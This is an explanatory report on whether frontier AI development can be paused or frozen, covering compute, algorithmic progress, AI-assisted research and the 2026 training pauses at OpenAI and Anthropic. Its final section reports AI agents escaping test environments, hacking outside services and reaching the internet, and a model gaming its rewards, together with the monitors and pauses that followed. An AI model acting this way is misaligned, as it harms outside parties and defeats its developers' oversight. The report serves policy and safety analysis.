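# Can AI progress be stopped suddenly, and what would a freeze leave in place?

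## What is frozen when AI development stops

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs whose abilities are stored in billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. A handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models and now release new ones every few months. Whether anyone could suddenly stop this development has become a practical question. According to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of frontier AI development.

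A freeze means that nobody is training a model more capable than the current best, whatever the cause. A pause is a temporary stop that a company or government chooses, and it may cover only part of training. A pause does not produce a freeze if a rival keeps training more capable models, and a freeze could happen without anyone choosing it, for instance if the supply of chips failed.

### One model from start to finish

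The first stage of building a model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and code. This is usually the largest stage, and it uses data, electricity and above all compute. Compute means the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or more loosely the chips that supply it. In an invented example, 50,000 chips each doing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 90 days would perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Large runs take weeks to months, so 90 days is a fair order of magnitude, but any figure for the length of a stage is rough because companies publish little about this.

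Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training then trains that same model further. Some of it uses examples of good answers. A large part is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and the training process rewards the successful attempts, so the chips spend much of their time running the model. RL works best in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Post-training also takes weeks or months. A company can repeat it on one pretrained model, so several releases may share a single pretraining run.

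Testing overlaps with post-training and needs far less compute, but it takes a lot of skilled labour. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes its testing process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff set up access to the model, try it on a small set of tasks, then run it six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs in all. These runs could in theory finish in a day, but the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating, so the whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

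The developer then releases the model. Anthropic's releases of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. After release, the work is inference, which means running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. Inference uses chips and power for as long as people use the model, but the model's weights stay the same.

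A fixed model's capabilities still depend on its scaffolding, the software that supplies tools, memory, several attempts or helper agents. An Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. By the company's account, the model coordinated more than 1,000 helper agents over eight days and produced a prototype that boots on a laptop. Without software to start the helper agents and run their code, the same weights could only have returned text.

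Most frontier companies keep their weights on servers they control and sell access, so Anthropic could switch Fable off tomorrow. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Baidu published the weights of a lower-cost model in November 2026. Baidu cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

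### How better methods stand in for chips

While one model is in use, researchers look for better ways to train the next. Much of this work is testing ideas at small scale. If a team trains forty small models to compare ways of mixing its data, then uses the best mix in the big run, the small runs count as experimental compute and the big run counts as training compute.

Successful experiments produce algorithmic progress, which means the same capability takes less compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3.5 each year, based on only two families of models. At that rate, a capability that took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP one year takes 10^26 the next. The paper defines effective compute as AC, where C is training compute and A is an algorithmic multiplier. A company that keeps its chips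 constant for a year while its methods improve by 3.5 times can train as though it had 3.5 times the chips. If it also quadruples its compute, its effective compute rises fourteenfold. A limit on chips alone therefore slows progress at the frontier without necessarily stopping it, unless new methods depend on ever more experimental compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. A single score averages over uneven skills. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software.

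METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It does not measure how long an AI can work unattended. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the figures for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

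### Five ways to stop

People who call for AI development to stop may mean any of five things. The table shows what would continue under each.

| Stop | Larger pretraining runs | RL and other post-training | Research on better methods | New chips | Use of existing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No larger pretraining runs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No training at all | No | No | Only theory and work on fixed models | Yes | Yes |
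| No capability research | Yes, with known methods | Yes, with known methods | No | Yes | Yes |
| No new chips | Yes, as far as installed chips allow | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No use of existing models | Yes | RL only if the ban exempts runs inside training | Yes, by people without AI help | Yes | No |

Only a ban on all training guarantees a freeze. A cap on pretraining might have been nearly as strict a few years ago, but developers now also use RL to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that training. The comparison is loose because the reasoning models also benefited from newer pretraining, but it suggests that much of AI progress would continue under a cap on pretraining.

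AI Futures Project proposes a simple way to enforce a ban on all training: require companies to spend 100% of their compute on inference for outside customers and leave idle whatever they cannot sell. The group notes that companies could still generate large amounts of training data before the ban starts and save it for later, and that their engineers would go on making inference cheaper. If a rule allowed some training, an outside firm could also use a company's model to produce and grade RL attempts, then send the results back to the company. The group would therefore also forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

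A ban on capability research is weak in a different way, because someone has to decide which research counts. AI Futures Project expects most projects to mix safety and capability work and doubts that a regulator could separate them. Even a perfectly enforced ban would let a company use last year's training methods on more chips and get a stronger model. If chip supply were halted instead, owners could still use the chips they had already installed for any purpose.

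A ban on using existing models is the one that ordinary customers would notice the same day. It would also slow research, because AI companies now rely on their own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Its researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep these tools for three months. METR spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models almost twice as fast as before October 2025. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls that share very uncertain. If the true figure is even half that share, a rule against using AI for AI research would slow frontier progress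 considerably, even if every training run went ahead. AI Futures Project suggests a milder rule that would let companies use only models at least nine months old for this work.

### One company, one country, everyone

Any of the five stops can apply to one company, one country or the whole world, and this affects the frontier at least as much as what the stop covers. A stop by one company, like the pauses of 2026, freezes only that company. When GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. At 14 points a year, that gap is about seven weeks of progress, and it is roughly the size of the index's margins of error. If OpenAI alone had stopped permanently at that point, the frontier would probably have moved on within a few months. In November, Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on many benchmarks.

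The gap is wider when a whole country stops. According to Epoch AI, every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A US stop could hold the frontier still for longer than that average, because Chinese developers learn partly through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and they would have no new US frontier models to distil. AI Futures Project allows about a year for China to catch up in that case. This estimate is a judgment by people who favour slowing down, but it seems right to expect a delay longer than seven months.

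A freeze can last only if it binds every capable developer. AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could delay AI development by years and potentially decades, while a stop by the United States alone would delay it by about a year. Such agreements would also let more unused chips pile up, and these would be ready for use if an agreement collapsed.

### Models already in the pipeline

The public can still get a stronger model after training stops, because companies hold finished models back while they test them, build safeguards and find the chips to serve them. For example, a hypothetical company might finish pretraining a model in January, post-training in March and testing in April, then release it in May. A cap on larger pretraining runs that began in February would not affect this model. A ban on all training that began in February would interrupt post-training, and the company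 could release a weaker version at most. If the ban began in April instead, the company could still release the finished model in May, and the capability of the best public model would rise a month into the freeze.

AI companies mostly keep secret how much they have in the pipeline, but METR's work at Anthropic provides some evidence. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, while METR arrived at 1.9. According to Infobae, METR explained that it had included data from models not yet released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on the report, argues that anyone who looks only at public models can still conclude that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump, but that the internal models rule this out. However, METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence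 that METR found most useful. Although the numbers are decent evidence that stronger models were awaiting release, they are a poor guide to how much stronger those models were.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports, less than two months after it announced a pause in training its most capable models. OpenAI could have trained the model before the pause and released it later, or the pause could already have ended. It is impossible to tell which from the dates alone.

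Conversely, a ban on public releases, which AI Futures Project lists among the possible targets, would flatten the public chart immediately while companies kept training stronger models for their own use.

### The pace a freeze would interrupt

Among public models, the ECI frontier has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-year freeze would forgo slightly less than the 16-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Time horizons have doubled roughly every four months. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it used until this autumn, and on 20 November 2026 it published an update with much longer tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The trend is more certain than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran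 METR's analysis with uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Both measures favour work that software can grade. In METR's update, staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models to be useful, according to Newsroom America. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that top the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than the benchmarks imply and grow more slowly. He is probably right that they are shorter, but OpenAI's own agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks in seven months,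 which is hard to call slow.

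## How capability growth depends on computing power

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons grew at a steady rate, and so did the compute that AI companies used for research and training. Whitfill and colleagues modeled the link between the two to estimate how a slowdown in compute would affect AI progress. Their model has two equations, and most disagreements about how a freeze would work are about the equation for research.

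### From compute to time horizon

The equation for capability is

Y = F(AC).

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better methods, so AC is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. Suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by s%. Then

growth of Y = s × (growth of A + growth of C).

Growth rates here are the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so when quantities multiply, their growth rates add. For instance, methods that improve by a factor of 3.5 each year have a growth rate of 1.25. Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

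The equation for research comes from a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^k.

The left side is the pace at which methods improve, and E is experimental compute. The exponent k measures how much faster research goes with more experiments, and b measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives

growth of A ∝ E^k / A^b.

Each discovery raises A^b and makes the next one harder, while each new batch of chips raises E^k. The growth of A stays constant only if the two rise at the same rate, which happens when it equals k/b times the growth of E. If methods improve faster than this for a while, A^b outruns E^k and progress slows down again. While compute grows as fast as it has, this adjustment has a half-life of months, so Whitfill and colleagues ignore it and put the steady rate into the equation for Y:

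growth of Y = s × (growth of C + (k/b) × growth of E).

If a company splits its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, and the result is

growth of Y = s × (1 + k/b) × growth of compute.

The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would halve the horizon's, as long as s doesn't change as models get bigger. Whitfill and colleagues infer that s has been constant, because horizon and compute both followed nearly straight lines on a logarithmic chart.

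The formula roughly fits the history. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010. With the lower figure and a k/b of 0.95, an earlier estimate for OpenAI, the formula predicts that the horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches what METR observed for 2019 to 2025. But horizons have lately doubled about every four months. Compute would have to grow about tenfold a year for the formula to explain this, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. Some of the recent speed probably comes from elsewhere. The obvious candidates are reinforcement learning and the use of AI in research, which the model does not represent separately.

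### Two model families and a forecast

If the theory is right, then among models that share the same methods and differ only in compute, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the slope should be the same whatever the methods are. Outsiders can check this. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, open-weight families in which the developer used much the same methods to train models of several sizes. They ran METR's tasks directly on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

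The test used 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. After the researchers gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, one shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The trend flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained its Llama models of different sizes on the same text, so the ratio of data to parameters fell as the models grew. When the researchers replaced actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training result, the figure rose to 94.9%. A curve that bends downwards fits better, at 97.2%. Two families are too few to distinguish a line from a gentle bend, and the researchers don't treat the test as decisive.

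The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. If the old trend in compute continued, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, they reach it in 2033. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than it would on the old trend. Distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress toward them falls in the years of slower growth. With the bent curve, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

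The projected years are probably too late, since they start from the seven-month doubling time. If the faster pace lasts, one-month tasks at 50% reliability could arrive before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, in which case the slowdown would barely delay them. The conclusion about distant milestones doesn't depend on the starting pace.

### Better methods on a fixed supply of chips

The forecast is for compute that grows more slowly. If compute stops growing altogether, the formula gives zero horizon growth only in the long run, after a period of adjustment. Whitfill and colleagues could reasonably ignore that adjustment, but it accounts for most of what happens in a freeze of one to three years.

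So take the research equation again and hold E constant. Let A start at 1, and call its initial growth rate g. Then dA/dt = g × A^(1−b). Multiplying both sides by A^(b−1) leaves g alone on the right, and the left side is now the rate of change of A^b/b. That quantity therefore rises by g every year, which gives

A = (1 + b·g·t)^(1/b)

after t years. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, integrates the same kind of equation and finds that A^b grows with the total research done so far. A constant amount of research each year adds a constant amount to A^b.

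The following example applies this formula and is not a forecast. It assumes that b = 1 and that methods are improving 3.5-fold a year when the freeze begins, so g = 1.25. A is 2.25 after one year and 4.75 after three. On the old trend, it would have been 3.5 after one year and about 43 after three. Research continues throughout and adds 1.25 to A every year, which more than doubles A in the first year but raises it by only about a third in the last.

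If companies are still allowed to train new models on this fixed supply, progress would slow but not stop. With s at 0.45, the time horizon would be about 1.4 times as long after one year and twice as long after three. On the seven-month trend, it would be 3.3 times as long after one year and 35 times as long after three. Cunningham and colleagues find that the ECI rises about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of 2.7. If better methods are worth as much as compute, frontier models would gain about 5 points in the first year and 2 in the third, compared with 14 a year now.

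The result depends a good deal on b. Parallel experiments partly duplicate one another, so doubling them should at most double the pace, which means k is no more than 1. If k/b is 0.95, b can't be much above 1, and the example is near the slow end of the range that estimate allows. With b = 0.5, A would reach 2.6 after one year and 8.3 after three. The starting rate is just as uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues give a 95% interval of about 2 to 37 times a year for algorithmic progress, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an early 2026 estimate of 10 times a year.

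A stop's effect on methods depends on whether it covers the experiments. The table applies the same arithmetic, with b = 1, to several kinds of stop.

| What stops | A after one year | A after three years | Best model meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 43 | Improves through methods and compute |
| Growth of all compute | 2.25 | 4.75 | Improves through methods only |
| Training runs, while experimental compute keeps growing | 3.5 | 43 | No new model |
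| Training runs, and growth of experimental compute | 2.25 | 4.75 | No new model |
| Training runs and experiments | 1 | 1 | No new model |

Stopping only final training runs would leave most of a company's research going. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that these runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while experiments used the rest. Similar estimates exist for Chinese companies. A company that moved the idle 10% to experiments would have 11% more compute for them. Its customers would see no progress during the stop, but the company could use its improved methods once the stop ended. The estimate counts any training that didn't affect the weights of a public product as an experiment, which might include a very large run. Anyone drafting a rule against "training" would therefore have to decide how large an experiment may be.

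If experiments stop as well, progress in the model stops because E is its only input, though real researchers could still do theory, study existing models and make inference more efficient. A partial cut in experiments would have a fairly similar effect to a complete one. With a tenth of today's experimental compute and k = 0.95, methods would improve by about 14% in the first year. On these assumptions, even an imperfectly enforced limit on experiments would slow research more than a perfectly enforced ban on large training runs.

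### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of this assumes that a better method gives the same multiplier to a university with 50 chips as to a company with 500,000. If some methods help only in very large runs, a cap on compute also reduces the gains from researchers' new ideas.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared historical models statistically and gave the usual estimate, that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It attributed roughly a fifth of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those gains by experiment. They replaced a small transformer's modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most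 of the modern changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding estimates from the literature for changes they didn't test, the researchers found a total gain of less than a factor of 100 at small scale.

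They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, and the gap widened with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. If the trend continued to the compute of 2023, the transformer would be 352 times more efficient. Developers also learned to balance model size against the amount of training data, which improves efficiency by a further factor of 3.7 at that scale. These two changes account for 88% of the gains that the team could reconstruct, again on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of what looks like steady progress from many ideas came from two big ones, whose benefits grew every year as companies bought more chips.

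Their largest models had about 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is extrapolated over several orders of magnitude and is sensitive to the slope they measured for LSTMs. They ran no experiments on data quality, and their analysis stops at 2023, before the reasoning models that have driven much progress since. But the gap already grows within the range they measured, so that finding doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

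If they are right, research on fixed compute would yield less than the table suggests, because part of the 3.5-fold trend came from scale. Companies would also find it harder to recognise good ideas, because a method that works well only in large runs can look mediocre in small ones, and someone has to pay for a large run to find out. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. A stop that allowed only small experiments would leave a company with many methods it had never tried at full size.

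Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case where capability equals training compute multiplied by either A or training compute, whichever is smaller. Better methods then raise capability only until A equals training compute, after which further progress requires more chips. They also give a reason to doubt that progress would stall this way in a long freeze. Companies may have found methods that work at large scale because they expected to have the compute for them and had no reason to look for others. If researchers knew that compute would stay flat for ten years, they would look for methods that suit small runs, as academic groups already do. Changing direction takes time, so it would probably make little difference in a freeze of a year or two.

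### Whether researchers can replace chips

Whitfill and colleagues leave labour out of their research equation. In an appendix they add it, giving it about two-thirds of the weight and assuming that staff numbers grow 1.6 times a year, both based on figures for OpenAI. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so leaving out labour hardly changes the estimated effect of a slowdown.

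Hiring matters more if compute stops growing. With the same numbers, hiring alone would keep methods improving by about 35% a year in the long run, and the horizon would double every five years. Tadepalli uses a figure for staff growth of about 2.3 times a year, which would raise the improvement in methods to around 70% a year. Such rapid hiring seems unlikely during a freeze, since the same investors pay for both chips and salaries. Still, progress with a fixed supply of chips clearly depends on how well labour can substitute for them.

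In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute between research compute and staff. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The ratio of research compute to staff rose by about 2.6% for each 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages. Companies that switch so readily to the cheaper input must find it easy to replace one with the other. For example, a careful researcher can learn as much from one well-chosen experiment as a careless one learns from five.

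But frontier models grew over the same years, so near-frontier experiments became more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate drops to about zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. The paper had no figures for research compute, so it assumed that research compute was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and the paper warns that the estimate of zero could be badly wrong as a result. In the later estimate for OpenAI, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, which is far from one-third even allowing for different definitions.

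If the higher estimate is right and companies could find more labour, a halt in chip supply would slow research less than the worked example suggests. More labour would not help if the estimate of zero is right. But a freeze would also stop frontier models from growing, so the same chips could run the same number of near-frontier experiments each year, rather than fewer and fewer as in the pessimistic version. Research would then continue at a constant absolute pace, much as in the example with b = 1.

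OpenAI's researchers would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their AI tools, so they evidently think AI labour can replace a fair amount of compute at today's levels. This doesn't show what they could do with the tools if they had no compute for experiments.

### AI as research labour

Almost all of these data come from years when only people did research, and a company can't copy its people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On a scale from Epoch AI, leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used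 internal platform.

These are Anthropic's own figures, drawn from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is itself risky. Counts of code are even less informative about research speed, because a team can write a lot of code while it waits for an experiment to finish. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and more than 80% of production code came from Claude, but The Decoder calls the real productivity gain unclear.

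Two Anthropic tests give some evidence of how well AI does research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety project in which nine Claude agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. Using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute, they closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. In the other test, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Anthropic sells Claude, however, and the first test had a measurable gap to close, which suits AI unusually well.

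AI labour matters so much for a freeze because it can build on its own results. Better methods make better models, which find better methods. If this loop is strong enough, progress accelerates even with constant chips and staff, and a cap on compute would fail. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop would have to be. They assume that methods (A) and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so a 1% rise in effort eventually gives a 1% rise in A. Since A and compute each add 6.5 ECI points for every factor of 2.7, progress accelerates only if each additional point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

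The estimate of the actual value comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any productivity gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. That is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. But the return is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

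Even 9% changes the worked example. Each rise in A now improves the models, which adds to research effort and lowers the effective b from 1 to about 0.4. By this arithmetic, A reaches 2.7 after one year on fixed chips and 9.6 after three, instead of 2.25 and 4.75. The extra gain depends on training new models, so stopping training runs would end it, because the better methods would no longer be used to make the AI researchers smarter.

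The newest estimate of the loop, published by Tadepalli in October 2026, is closer to the threshold for self-sustaining progress. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of compute supplies on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With 1 as the threshold, he estimates the return on capability at 3.45 and the return on efficiency at 1.07, and both 95% intervals include 1. Progress on fixed compute and staff became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. His model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so the figure is probably too high for predicting what would happen under a cap.

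His framework is more informative about a stop of training runs. During one, efficiency could still improve, but the share of tasks that AI can do would hardly change, apart from what better scaffolding adds. Research then hits a ceiling, because the remaining tasks wait for people. With his central assumption about how far one task can make up for another, the ceiling is about 2.2 times the research capacity of the human staff alone if AI can do 26% of the tasks, and about 6 times if it can do half, however cheap AI labour becomes. (The 26% is borrowed from Anthropic's index for illustration, and people still supervise that work.)

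Running more copies of the same model also seems to stop helping fairly soon. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and its returns fell much more slowly. Some targets also have hard limits. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its possible efficiency can at most double that efficiency.

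If training runs stopped, companies would keep the help they already get from AI. If experiments were running at the nearly doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic when the stop began, g would be 2.5 instead of 1.25. With a constant supply of chips and no new models, A would then reach 3.5 after one year and 8.5 after three. The one-year figure matches the progress in methods under the old trend, when the supply of chips was still growing.

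## Pauses by AI companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training more than once in 2026. Each pause covered one company and only some of its work, so none produced a freeze. They are still the best evidence on how quickly a developer can stop and what happens when it does.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
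| OpenAI, summer | Agents hacked outside systems during a test in July; an upcoming model looked very capable at hacking | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | RL resumed with tighter isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest RL run | The same | The largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August | The same, plus preparation of GPT-6 Astra for release | OpenAI restarted the run under new security rules |
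| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Customer products | Work resumed after security tests and repairs |
| Anthropic, summer | Claude models entered outside systems during tests | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Other RL, customer products | Most had resumed by 31 August |
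| Anthropic, next model | No incident | Pretraining of the next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Releases such as Claude Fable 5.2 | Still in force; Anthropic may extend it |

### How quickly OpenAI stopped

Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately halted every run in its research clusters that let a frontier model execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to execute code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume.

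OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. By then it was also worried about its unreleased model Astra, because early evidence suggested that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended, and didn't give the start date.

The largest RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back large runs for future versions of Astra, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI first described the largest run as "planned" and later said it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear how much training the hold interrupted.

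The September pause followed a smaller incident, in which a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, which quotes OpenAI's own report, dates the incident to 20 September. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September, while a fuller Reuters report, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), gives only the month. The 20th is almost certainly right, because ANI quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

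That count seems to start when OpenAI stopped the affected run. The wider pause became public on 25 September, so it lasted between six and 11 days. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) connects the pause with other incidents from the summer and describes it as a halt to development. OpenAI said in its report that it paused because of the gap in its network restrictions. Before resuming, the company had teams of agents attack its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found, and barred internet access for frontier training. It said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident.

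A developer can evidently stop within days, and can probably stop a single run within hours. OpenAI controls its own clusters and needs nobody's permission. Under its August rules, when a monitor raises a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI has also paused internal use of one model when problems emerged, then restored limited access. Restarting takes longer because the company has to check each workload, and some runs were still on hold two weeks after OpenAI announced that its summer pause was over.

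### Pauses at Anthropic

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests run by a third party. A similar incident in a UK government test became public on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, discloses that the company then paused higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks and the software in which the model attempts them. During the pause, Anthropic built a monitor to detect escape attempts. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

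Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its summer pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Anthropic disclosed its own pause less than two weeks later. Given the dates, some of its training was probably on hold when it made that statement, or had been shortly before, and outsiders had no obvious way to tell.

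Anthropic had interrupted its RL work earlier in the year as well. In February it rolled back three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. Anthropic probably recovered part of this time later, since training on broken tasks wastes compute.

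Also in April, Anthropic started moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers from pretraining and RL to safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions these moves alongside the response to the July incidents, but Anthropic's post states that they came before the incidents and that most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer.

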